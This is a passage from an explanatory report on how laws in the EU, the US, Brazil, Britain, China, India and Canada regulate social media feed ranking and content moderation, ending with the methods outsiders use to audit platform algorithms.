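The author then has at least six months to complain, and the platform can't decide the complaint using software alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform decides to leave it up. Anyone still dissatisfied can go to a certified independent body, but its decisions aren't binding.

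These rights depend on the platform's reason for restricting the post. On a plain reading of Article 17, X owes the author no explanation if its ranking lowers a post because users are likely to report it. A platform can therefore use ranking to demote a post without giving the explanation it would owe if it called the demotion moderation.

Platforms can also make these rights tedious to use. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding. Facebook and Instagram users will be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of 11 to 20, and add an explanation and up to three files when they contest a decision. Meta has four months to make the changes.

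The DSA addresses the language gaps in moderation mainly through reporting. For each official language of the member states, very large platforms must publish the accuracy of their moderation software, the number of moderators they have and those moderators' language skills. The law sets no minimum, and it doesn't require figures for languages such as Arabic that many residents speak but no member state has made official (X reported its Arabic moderators anyway). However, risk assessments must consider "specific regional or linguistic aspects", so a platform that finds its hate-speech classifier failing in Maltese has identified a risk that it may have to reduce.

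### Systemic risks

A systemic risk is a harm to society as a whole that could come from a platform's design or use. Article 34 lists four groups: the spread of illegal content; damage to fundamental rights, including free expression and media pluralism; damage to civic discourse, elections and public security; and gender-based violence and damage to public health, minors and people's well-being. Very large platforms must examine how their recommender and moderation systems affect each of these risks, and whether fake or automated accounts could exploit those systems. They must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

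Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. It suggests some, including testing and adapting recommender systems, but leaves the choice to the platform. A company whose ranking promoted insults during elections could give replies less weight when ranking political posts, as Facebook eventually did with predicted comments, try bridging, or demote hostile posts.

In the earlier example, a platform may keep ranking the insult above the council summary, because the insult is lawful. It must disclose that predicted replies raise a post's rank. If it is very large, it must also offer a feed without profiling and consider whether ranking insults first, across millions of feeds, harms civic discourse. If it demotes the insult for breaking a rule against abuse, it must give the author an explanation and a way to appeal.

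The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, published its first yearly report on systemic risks in November 2025. According to *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), the Board stressed that these risks concern design and large-scale effects, not individual posts.

That distinction is useful but hard to maintain. Any effective measure against lawful posts that do harm in large numbers will reduce how many people see them, which is one reason US officials accuse the DSA of censorship. Article 35 requires platforms to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights. Since free expression is among the things the DSA protects, a platform can break the law by demoting too much as well as too little. The DSA doesn't define the right balance, so much depends on what the Commission and the courts accept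 as adequate.

### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission's 2026 cases on feed design are all at the preliminary findings stage, meaning the Commission has made accusations after an investigation but may change them. According to IT-Online, the company can then examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the Board. If the Commission still believes the company broke the law, it can issue a final decision with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also accept binding commitments, as it did with Meta in November.

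The first set of findings, on 6 February, concerned TikTok's "addictive design", meaning infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) argues that constant new content puts users into "autopilot mode". The Commission accuses TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It also considers TikTok's remedies weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parents need time and skill to set up parental controls. It wants TikTok to switch off infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender.

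TikTok called this a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge it by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Its parent company, ByteDance, had reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. If the 6% cap applies to the parent, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion. The largest DSA fine so far, on AliExpress, was €550 million.

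In July, the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram. It listed the same four features and accused Meta of failing to assess or reduce the harm they could do to users' physical and mental health. In separate findings that month on minors' TikTok accounts, the Commission said that TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other users through the "For You" feed. That would keep the videos out of the pool of candidates, whatever their scores.

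The findings of 6 November dealt most directly with ranking. They concern "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches or likes one kind of video gets more and more of it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* gives videos about sadness, isolation and body image as examples. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials told journalists that they had deliberately examined videos that were legal and allowed by TikTok's own rules. They argued that one video about what somebody eats in a day may be harmless, but hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable teenager.

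The investigators used TikTok's internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. They said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. They concluded that TikTok had identified some of the risks itself but failed to analyse them properly, and that its safeguards didn't work. Its attempts to diversify the feed were ineffective, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The investigators kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't prepare for them, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge the results.

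TikTok replied that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented its architecture and its commitment to safety. It said it gave users "direct and intuitive control", according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the findings also have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. Officials told Martin that they were already looking beyond TikTok.

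### Ranking without viewing time

The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences and to stop using viewing time to recommend videos. In the scoring formula, that means setting the weight of predicted viewing time to zero. The DSA does not mention viewing time. The Commission bases the demand on Article 35, arguing that milder measures have failed to reduce the risk.

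Excluding viewing time from the ranking would matter a lot in a feed of short videos, because people can watch for an hour without pressing a button. A girl who watches a sad video to the end gives the system a strong signal to show her more, although she may not want another. If she later taps "not interested", the system weighs that tap against all the minutes she has spent watching similar videos. The tap would count for much more without viewing time.

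Facebook's success with a model trained on users' ratings of short videos gives this idea some support. But Facebook added the ratings to its other signals, so its test can't show what happens when a platform removes viewing time. Removing it might worsen recommendations for people who watch a lot but rarely rate or like anything.

The effect on political posts depends on what replaces viewing time. If a platform only removed viewing time from the score, likes, comments and shares would count for more, and comments helped the insult rank above the council summary. A fix designed for teenagers' mental health could then make political feeds more hostile. Ranking by what people say they want should avoid this, but when Milli and colleagues tried it, people saw less from the other side. A regulator who cares about plural debate would have to watch for that.

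### A chronological feed that stays on

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, used the DSA to change Facebook and Instagram within months, while the Commission's investigation of TikTok was in its second year. The group sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before the Dutch election of 29 October. Both apps already had a chronological feed, but it was hard to find. Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules* describes how Instagram hid the option behind its logo and Facebook put it in a separate menu. Neither app kept the user's choice.

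Bits of Freedom argued that public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they are seeing and why. On 2 October, the District Court of Amsterdam found that Meta had broken the DSA. It ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice of feed when they reopen the app or move to another section (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). The court held that a choice that doesn't last defeats the law's purpose of giving users "genuine autonomy, freedom of choice, and control" (quoted in Bits of Freedom, *Meta implements and appeals court orders*).

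Dutch users have had a lasting option to choose a chronological feed since 1 January 2026. Meta appealed, and the court of appeal upheld the order on 10 March. Meta said that it had complied but would continue to challenge the ruling, according to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) concerns a preliminary injunction, so a full trial could still reach a different result. In Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's"), a policy adviser writes that the group had used Meta's apps more than ever in recent months to check whether the company was obeying the court.

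The DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) calls the October ruling the first of its kind and a case study in private enforcement, in which users or organizations go to court instead of waiting for a regulator. This route is faster, but the order covers only the Netherlands, so someone in Belgium can't rely on it.

Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, could extend the result across the EU. Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the regulator is responsible for the company's compliance with many of the DSA's rules throughout the EU. On 5 May 2026, it opened investigations into Facebook and Instagram. It is examining whether users can choose and change their ranking directly and easily, as Article 27 requires, and whether the apps use manipulative design to steer people away from the feed that doesn't use profiling, which Article 25 would prohibit. It can't enforce Article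 38, because only the Commission can enforce the special duties of very large platforms. Both investigations were still open in early December.

Meta has a commercial reason to resist the Dutch ruling, since people spend less time on its services when their feeds are chronological. The ruling's political effect is likely to be small, because switching people from ranked to chronological feeds didn't change their opinions in the experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram. The case for making users' choice of feed last is based on their right to decide what they see, and the court didn't need evidence that a lasting choice would improve elections.

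### Elections: two open cases

The DSA lists harm to elections and civic discourse as a systemic risk, but the Commission has acted more slowly on this risk than on the protection of minors.

The first concerns X, against which the Commission opened proceedings in December 2023. They cover, among other things, X's measures against manipulation that threatens civic discourse and elections, including Community Notes. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but that decision settled other parts of the case and left this one open. On 26 January 2026, the same month X introduced its new ranking system, the Commission extended the proceedings on X's recommender.

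The second concerns TikTok and Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled poorly, won the first round on 24 November. The constitutional court annulled the election on 6 December, after declassified intelligence documents alleged a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok. Later that month, the Commission opened proceedings on whether TikTok had properly assessed and reduced the risks to elections from manipulation of its recommender and from paid political content.

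According to Pingen, the TikTok election case was still open in December 2025, when the Commission settled a separate dispute over TikTok's advertising records. The Commission appears to have issued no preliminary findings on elections or civic discourse in either case by early December 2026, two years after the Romanian vote.

The Commission hasn't explained the delay, but there are good reasons to expect such cases to be harder than those about minors. Article 28 of the DSA separately requires platforms to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors, but the DSA has no equivalent duty for voters and doesn't define civic discourse. Most people also agree that a feed shouldn't drive a 14-year-old towards self-harm, whereas whether a calm feed is better than an angry one depends on which of Helberger's four models of democracy one adopts.

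Evidence of harm to elections is also harder to obtain. Investigators can count how many sad videos a test account receives or how often teenagers open an app at night, but nobody can rerun an election with a different algorithm. In Romania, where only the top two candidates went through to the runoff, fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, or about 0.03% of the votes cast. An experiment with 20,000 people, half of them on each feed, can reliably detect a change in voting only if it is about two percentage points or more. An influence far too small for such an experiment to detect could therefore have changed who reached the runoff.

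The third difficulty is political. The 2023 experiment found that X's ranking favours conservative activists. If the Commission ordered X to change that ranking, conservatives would accuse the Commission of interfering in politics. The rabbit-hole case avoids much of this problem because it concerns repetition, and the officials could leave political opinions out of it.

The Commission doesn't have to prove that TikTok changed the result in Romania. Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, so it would be enough to show that TikTok failed to assess an obvious way of manipulating its recommender, or did too little about it. The Commission can compare TikTok's conduct with its own guidelines on election risks. Such a case would mainly be about fake accounts and undisclosed payments. It would be much harder to prove that a ranking harms debate when nobody is cheating, which is the subject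 of most research on engagement ranking.

### Advance notice for news organizations

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, gives news organizations extra protection from moderation. Under Article 18, a media company can declare to a very large platform that it is editorially independent, that it follows recognized regulation or self-regulation, and that people review any AI-generated content it publishes. A platform that accepts the declaration must give the company its reasons before suspending the account or restricting a story for breaking the platform's rules. The company then has 24 hours to reply, or less in a crisis.

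An ordinary user gets an explanation only when the restriction takes effect, and a later appeal is nearly useless for breaking news. But the protection of advance notice has large exceptions. It doesn't apply to illegal content, or when the platform is acting under its DSA duties to protect minors and reduce systemic risks. A platform that considers a story a risk to an election might therefore be able to demote it without advance notice.

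Like Article 17 of the DSA, Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act depends on the platform restricting content for breaking its terms. A news organization that lost traffic after a change to the ranking formula, as BuzzFeed did after Facebook's 2018 change, would therefore get no warning under Article 18. The article also doesn't help a resident who posts her own summary of a council report, since she isn't a media company. Platforms have to decide whose declarations of media status to accept, which gives them some power over who counts as the press. If they accepted every declaration, propaganda outlets could claim the same privilege.

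### The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act

Two proposals from autumn 2026 would regulate design more directly. Neither is law yet, and the European Parliament and the member states can still change both.

The KIDS Act, proposed in September, would prohibit platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. The word "solely" could make it weak, because most large platforms already add quality scores to their engagement predictions. Unless the final law says how much other signals must count, a platform might comply by giving them a tiny weight.

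The Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November, is a consumer law that would apply to businesses generally, including shops, games and social media. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that its Article 10 would prohibit deceptive and manipulative interfaces in nearly the same words as Article 25 of the DSA. The DSA's version applies only to online platforms and excludes practices already covered by EU consumer or data protection law. The new article would close that gap. The Commission could investigate some widespread breaches itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Companies would have 12 months to comply once the law is in force.

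Article 17 of the proposal mainly requires companies to let users turn off autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for using an app every day and some features of AI services. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights objects that this leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to hold their attention. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

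Domínguez de Olazábal expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tedious that people blamed the privacy rules. The Dutch case supports this concern, because Meta offered a choice that users struggled to find and couldn't keep. The proposal would partly address the problem by banning deliberately complicated refusals and repeated requests to reverse a decision, but even a clearly presented setting doesn't help people who never change it.

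In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. This is weak evidence of what most Europeans would choose, because the figure excludes everyone who opposed action and people who answer consultations tend to have strong views. Some users like autoplay and would be annoyed at having to turn it on, but they would have to do so only once if the law also required companies to remember the choice.

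Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether a company could use the off switch as a defence. Some addictive features may already be illegal under the proposal's general ban on manipulation, and the proposal doesn't make clear whether letting users turn them off would make them lawful.

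## How do other legal systems handle the same conflict?

The DSA requires the largest platforms to look for harm to society but lets them choose most of the remedies. American courts treat many of a platform's decisions about posts as its own speech, which limits what legislatures can require. Chinese rules specify which values platforms must promote.

| Law or ruling | Main value it protects | What it demands of ranking or moderation |
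|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | Free speech | Nothing; it stops governments from dictating the mix of viewpoints |
| California and New York feed laws | Children's health, parents' control | No feed based on a minor's data without a parent's consent |
| Brazil's 2025 ruling | Safety from illegal content, including attacks on democracy | Act on notices and stop the gravest content from spreading widely |
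| UK Online Safety Act | Safety, especially children's | Assess risks and keep harmful content out of children's feeds |
| China's 2022 rules | Officially approved values | Promote approved content and let users switch personalization off |
| India's IT rules | Public order, national security | Remove posts quickly when officials order it |
| Canadian and Quebec laws | Local and French-language culture | Make local works easy to find |
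| US law on TikTok | National security | Take the algorithm out of Chinese control |

### Curation as speech in the United States

In 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing conservatives. Texas barred them from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint expressed, and Florida protected political candidates and news organizations. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts, which hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But a majority explained how the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech applies to the platforms' main feeds. When Facebook or YouTube removes, labels or demotes posts under its own content rules, it makes expressive choices, much as a newspaper editor does. A state may not override those choices to get what it considers a better balance of views.

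This rules out other state laws besides the Texas one. A state that favoured Helberger's deliberative model could not order Facebook to give each party equal space, and a state that wanted calmer politics probably could not order X to demote hostile posts. If a platform chose to rank posts in either way, the same ruling would help protect the platform from a state that objected.

The Court analysed only Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, as the digital rights group EFF points out. A footnote set aside feeds that "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same doubt about an algorithm that simply shows people whatever it predicts they will like. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) concluded that the Court had signalled protection mainly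 for platforms' enforcement of their content guidelines. McBrien is a lawyer at EPIC, a privacy group that supports regulating feeds.

The original dispute is still unresolved. In June 2026, a federal judge in Florida again described moderation as protected speech but refused to decide the case without a trial, according to Techdirt's *facial challenge* page.

### Are personalized feeds speech?

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, raises the question that the footnote left open. It defines an "addictive feed" as one that selects or ranks users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device, but excludes posts from accounts the viewer has expressly asked to see. A platform that knows a user is a minor needs a parent's verified consent to provide such a feed. It must also let parents limit their child's time on the feed, with a default of one hour a day. From January 2027,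 platforms must assess whether users are minors.

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged the law first. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit let the feed rules stand but blocked a rule on like counts, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025). The opinion by Nelson (2025) in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* placed feeds on a spectrum from those that express a platform's own message to those that reflect users' preferences. Each company would have to show where its feed belonged.

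Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately. On 5 August 2026, Judge Davila refused to block the feed rules because the companies had not shown that they were likely to win (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). The order divides the making of a feed into two stages. First, the platform applies written rules to exclude content such as hate speech. This exclusion expresses a moral judgment and can be protected speech. Then models score the remaining posts by each user's predicted reactions. Davila called the result "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. For example, a platform shows someone cat videos because a model predicts that she will watch them, not to express an opinion about cats.

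The mirror comparison fits a platform's predictions about users better than the weights it gives those predictions. Whether a user is likely to reply is a fact about the user, but X decided that a reply is worth ten likes, and another platform could turn the same predictions into a very different feed. The companies made a related argument, that their employees had chosen what the algorithms should maximize. Davila answered that choosing to maximize engagement conveys no message about any particular content. That is reasonable for a feed ranked only by engagement, but less convincing for platforms that also score posts for being informative or clickbait, because those scores are judgments about the content itself.

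Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that Davila turned a question the Supreme Court had postponed into a reason to deny protection. Calvert (2026) argues in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* that the ruling also makes it harder for minors to find lawful content they enjoy. Mackey (2026) reports in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that EFF told the appeals court the law violates teenagers' right to receive other people's speech. This objection would hold even if a feed were only a mirror, because the posts in it are still speech.

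The law also regulates the use of personal data rather than engagement itself. Facebook's model trained on viewers' survey ratings would produce an "addictive feed" because it uses each person's history to predict what that person would rate highly. A feed that showed every teenager the posts with the most replies would not count, even if it contained many insults.

Davila also declined to suspend the rules during the appeal (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). In October, the state urged the Ninth Circuit to uphold them (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026). Meta says the rules would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable" (quoted in MediaPost, *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations*, 2026). Stanciuc sees the ruling as a template for other states (*Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*,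 2026).

New York's similar rules are due to take effect on 25 January 2027. Adults will have to prove their age to keep their personalized feeds, though not necessarily with a government document (Vielkind, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*, 2026). The rules also ban notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's permission. NetChoice sued on 23 November, arguing that the age checks burden adults and that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech (*NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules*, 2026). Arkansas has tried a broader ban, on algorithms that could "cause" harms such as eating disorders or addiction, which has also been challenged (MediaPost, *NetChoice To Court*, 2026). Platforms would find that ban much harder to follow because it is defined by outcomes rather than by a way of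 ranking.

There is little evidence that these laws will help children. California's legislature cited teenagers' heavy use of social media and a Surgeon General's report linking such use to poor sleep and depression, but these correlations can't show that personalized ranking is the cause. The experiments with chronological feeds suggest that minors would spend less time online, but the participants were adults.

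### Liability in Brazil, duties of care in Britain

Brazil used to protect platforms almost as strongly as the United States does. Under Article 19 of its 2014 internet law, a platform was liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove the post, as WILMap's *Supreme court themes 533 and 987* explains. In one of the cases that ended this rule, somebody used a fake Facebook profile to insult people in another person's name. The person impersonated, who had no Facebook account, had the profile reported through Facebook's reporting tool, but it stayed up, according to the Supreme Court's summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*.

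On 26 June 2025, the court declared Article 19 partly unconstitutional by eight votes to three, reasoning that it no longer did enough against disinformation and crime online (Chambers' *Brazilian Supreme Court Modifies the Internet Civil Framework and Expands Platform Liability*). Until Brazil's Congress passes a new law, the rules depend on the kind of post:

- For most illegal posts and for fake accounts, a platform can become liable once somebody notifies it.
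- For defamation and similar offences, liability still requires a court order.
- For paid posts and posts spread by bots, the court presumes liability unless the platform acted diligently and promptly.
- For the gravest content, such as attacks on democracy, terrorism and child sexual abuse, a platform must prevent mass circulation. It is liable for a systemic failure, but not for one missed post.

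In June 2026, Brazil's Supreme Court (STF) unanimously settled requests to clarify its ruling on the Marco Civil da Internet and gave platforms 60 days to adapt (Coutinho, 2026, *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras*). The new rules can also apply to lawsuits already in progress (Jornal de Brasília, 2026, *STF aprova ajustes em tese sobre Marco Civil da Internet*). Brazil's government and data protection authority also want public supervision of platforms (Coutinho, 2026, *STF deve dar sinalização final sobre Marco Civil*).

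The free-expression group Artigo 19 (2025) criticized the presumption of liability, the uncertainty over what counts as a systemic failure, and the limits of automated moderation. These problems reinforce one another, because a company that can be sued for illegal posts it misses, but rarely for lawful posts it removes, has a reason to lower its classifier's threshold even if that flags more lawful posts. The threat of liability may still do some good in Brazil, because X had few Portuguese-speaking moderators relative to the number of posts when Tonneau and colleagues studied its staffing.

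Most of the evidence shows what platforms have built rather than the effects of those systems. X's published code includes a filter for Brazil's electoral law, which shows that a platform can apply national rules in its ranking system, but not that voters saw fewer falsehoods.

The British Online Safety Act of 2023 relies on a regulator, Ofcom, instead of lawsuits by individuals. Services must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it. Ofcom can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, and the duties to protect children took effect in July 2025.

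Under Ofcom's children's code, a service whose recommender puts children at risk should keep pornography and posts promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of their feeds, and should rank some other harmful material lower, including violent and bullying posts. California's law restricts the use of a child's data, regardless of what a post contains. The British code allows personalization but restricts certain kinds of content, some of it lawful, so an American state that copied it would face a much harder First Amendment challenge.

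The Act does much less about adults' political feeds. In 2022, the government dropped a plan to regulate content that was legal but harmful to adults. The Act still requires the largest services to consider the importance of democratic debate when they moderate, and to treat a wide range of political opinions alike. But these duties apply only to services on a register that Ofcom postponed in 2025 after a legal challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation. In July 2025, a parliamentary committee concluded that the Act would have made little difference to the false claims behind the 2024 riots, even if it had been fully in force.

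### Approved values in China, removal orders in India

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, require platforms to uphold "mainstream values" and actively present content that conforms to them in prominent places, such as home pages, lists of popular searches and pop-up windows. In terms of the scoring formula, this means the state requires a bonus for approved posts. Services that can influence public opinion must also file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

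The same rules contain protections that European and American campaigners have asked for. Platforms must offer recommendations that don't use personal characteristics, or an easy way to turn recommendations off. They also may not use algorithms that induce addiction. The opt-out requirement became law more than a year before the DSA's equivalent applied. It lets people control personalization, but not which political views the platform may show them.

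Yingdan Lu and Jennifer Pan reported in 2022 that accounts linked to the government produced a large share of the trending videos on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. Most of the videos had nothing to do with politics, and they looked more like videos from celebrities and ordinary users than videos from official media. The study used videos from before the rules took effect, so it can't measure the rules' influence. But it suggests that a state can win attention on a feed by making entertaining videos, which would make it harder to isolate the effect of a ranking duty.

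India's government regulates online content mainly by ordering its removal. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets officials block content for reasons such as national security and public order, usually in secret. A platform that ignores a valid removal notice under the separate IT rules risks losing its protection from liability for users' posts. In February 2026, the government cut the time for obeying such notices from 36 hours to three, which leaves a platform little chance of getting a court to review a notice before it must comply.

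Indian courts have set some limits. In September 2024, the Bombay High Court struck down a rule that would have let a government unit label posts about the government's own business as false, which would have pressured platforms to remove them. But in September 2025, the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to Sahyog, a portal through which many officials can send removal notices. It held that X, a foreign company, could not claim the free-speech right that India's constitution gives to citizens, and declined to follow American precedents. X appealed. The government then allowed only more senior officials to issue notices and required them to give reasons.

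During fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, X said the Indian government had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts in India, in most cases without identifying the unlawful posts. Blocking an entire account also blocks its lawful posts, including future ones. Because many blocking orders are secret, the public can't judge whether they prevented violence or mainly silenced critics.

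### Making local culture visible

Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 allows the broadcasting regulator to set conditions on the "discoverability" of Canadian programmes, meaning how easily people come across them. The regulator can ask for a result but cannot require a specific algorithm, so the company decides how to achieve it. The government also told the regulator not to regulate people who post on social media, so the law affects services such as Netflix and Spotify more than feeds of users' posts.

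In late 2025, Quebec passed its own law, which recognizes a right to discover French-language cultural content and lets the government set how much of it streaming services must offer and how visible it must be. The law addresses the problem of the minority-language items that most readers skip, since a ranking model trained on data from a mainly English-speaking continent is unlikely to promote a song in French.

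YouTube warned Canada's Parliament that forced promotion could backfire. If people skip a recommended Canadian video because they don't want it, the system treats the video as unpopular and recommends it less in other countries. This feedback loop is plausible, but a platform could avoid much of the damage by leaving the required recommendations out of its training data.

The effects of a related Canadian law, the Online News Act, are clearer. It was meant to support local journalism by requiring large platforms to pay news organizations for links. Meta responded in August 2023 by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated that news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms. Companies have less opportunity to respond this way to discoverability rules, since a music service can't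 easily drop music.

### A new owner for TikTok's US algorithm

In 2024, the US Congress required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to give up control of the US service or see it banned. Lawmakers feared that China could collect Americans' data and covertly influence what they watched. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the risk to data. It therefore didn't decide whether fear of a manipulated feed would have been enough to justify the law. A ruling that it was enough would have been difficult to reconcile with *Moody*.

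A joint venture took over TikTok in the United States in January 2026. The technology company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. ByteDance licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture, which promised to retrain it on US users' data and store it in Oracle's cloud. The venture also controls US content moderation. The law bars ByteDance from cooperating in running the algorithm, and critics questioned whether a licence ends its involvement.

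Within days, some users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of President Trump's immigration raids. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre. Such complaints can't show whether the suppression was deliberate, because a fault, a retrained model and deliberate demotion can all look the same to a user whose video gets no views. The transfer changed who may set the weights, but the law doesn't define a fair feed. If the new owners wanted to favour one party, *Moody* would probably protect their right to do so openly.

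### One country or the whole world?

A platform can usually obey one country's order to remove a post by hiding it from users who appear to be in that country. Some users will get around this with a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from elsewhere, so authorities sometimes demand worldwide removal.

Courts disagree about when they may order platforms to remove content worldwide. In 2019, the EU's highest court held that Europeans' right to have search results removed did not require Google to remove them worldwide. Nine days later, it held that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering Facebook to remove a defamatory post everywhere. In 2024, Australia's online safety regulator tried to make X hide videos of a church stabbing from users worldwide. A judge declined to extend a temporary order to hide them, and the regulator dropped the case.

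A worldwide order can also fail where the company is based. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google to remove a company's websites from its search results in every country. Google went to a federal court in California, which blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has met similar resistance. It fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its requests for information, but 4chan had already sued Ofcom in Washington.

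If every country could remove posts worldwide, people everywhere would see only what the strictest governments allowed. Limiting orders to one country avoids this, although some people will get around them. This approach suits ranking rules particularly well. Meta let Dutch users keep a chronological feed without changing anyone else's, and few people would use a VPN to escape a setting they can switch off.

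### The US charge that Europe censors Americans

In May 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who censor Americans. An early target was Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court justice who had ordered platforms to block accounts. The United States revoked his visa in July and imposed financial sanctions on him, which it lifted in December. It also raised tariffs on Brazilian goods, citing Brazil's treatment of US platforms as one reason.

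The dispute with Europe intensified in December 2025, when the Commission fined X. Pingen lists three violations: a misleading blue checkmark that anyone could buy, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers' access to data. X could fix all of these without removing any American's post, but Rubio called the fine an attack on American platforms and the American people.

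Later that month, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming SAP and Spotify among others. On 23 December, the State Department barred five Europeans from the country. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped create the DSA. The others worked for organizations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The Commission condemned the bans, said Europe had a sovereign right to regulate its own market, and promised to respond quickly if necessary to defend that right. In 2026, it issued its findings against TikTok and Meta.

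The American charge has some basis. In August 2024, Breton wrote to Musk before an interview with Trump on X, warning about harmful content that might reach Europeans. The interview was between two Americans during a US election. The Commission said it had not agreed to the letter. Companies may also change their worldwide rules to satisfy the EU, because one set of rules is cheaper to run than several. An American could then have a lawful post removed because of European pressure.

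The DSA doesn't require platforms to apply European rules outside Europe. It leaves the definition of illegal content to other European and national laws, and limits the reach of removal orders to what is strictly necessary. If Meta applies a European rule in Ohio to save money, that is Meta's own decision, and it is protected speech under *Moody*.

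## How can outsiders check what a platform's algorithm does?

In January 2026, TikTok users complained that the app was suppressing videos critical of immigration raids, and nobody outside the company could tell whether they were right. In an audit, outsiders or appointed examiners test what an algorithm does in practice. An audit can show that a feed favours one party's posts, but finding out why is much harder because the company holds most of the necessary evidence.

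### Five kinds of evidence

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | What the feed gives to accounts that behave in a controlled way | What real people see |
| Data donated by users | What real people saw | What they would have seen if they had behaved differently |
| Published code | Which rules and weights the company wrote | What the trained model has learned, or whether the company runs this code |
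| Official data access | Which posts exist and how far they spread | Anything the platform leaves out |
| Company risk reports | Which risks and remedies the company recognizes | Whether the remedies work, unless the company publishes results |

Test accounts, often called sock puppets, are fake profiles that researchers operate, usually with software. Researchers can make two accounts differ in a single respect, such as the party they follow, and trace differences between their feeds to that difference. But test accounts don't fully reproduce how real people use a platform. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, covered four topics in one location for ten days. Each account had one interest, whereas real teenagers have several, and new accounts may get different recommendations from old ones. Findings can also go out of date quickly. *Beyond the Checkbox*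 (2026) cites a re-examination of TikTok audits subtitled "Poor Reproducibility and Short-term Validity of Findings".

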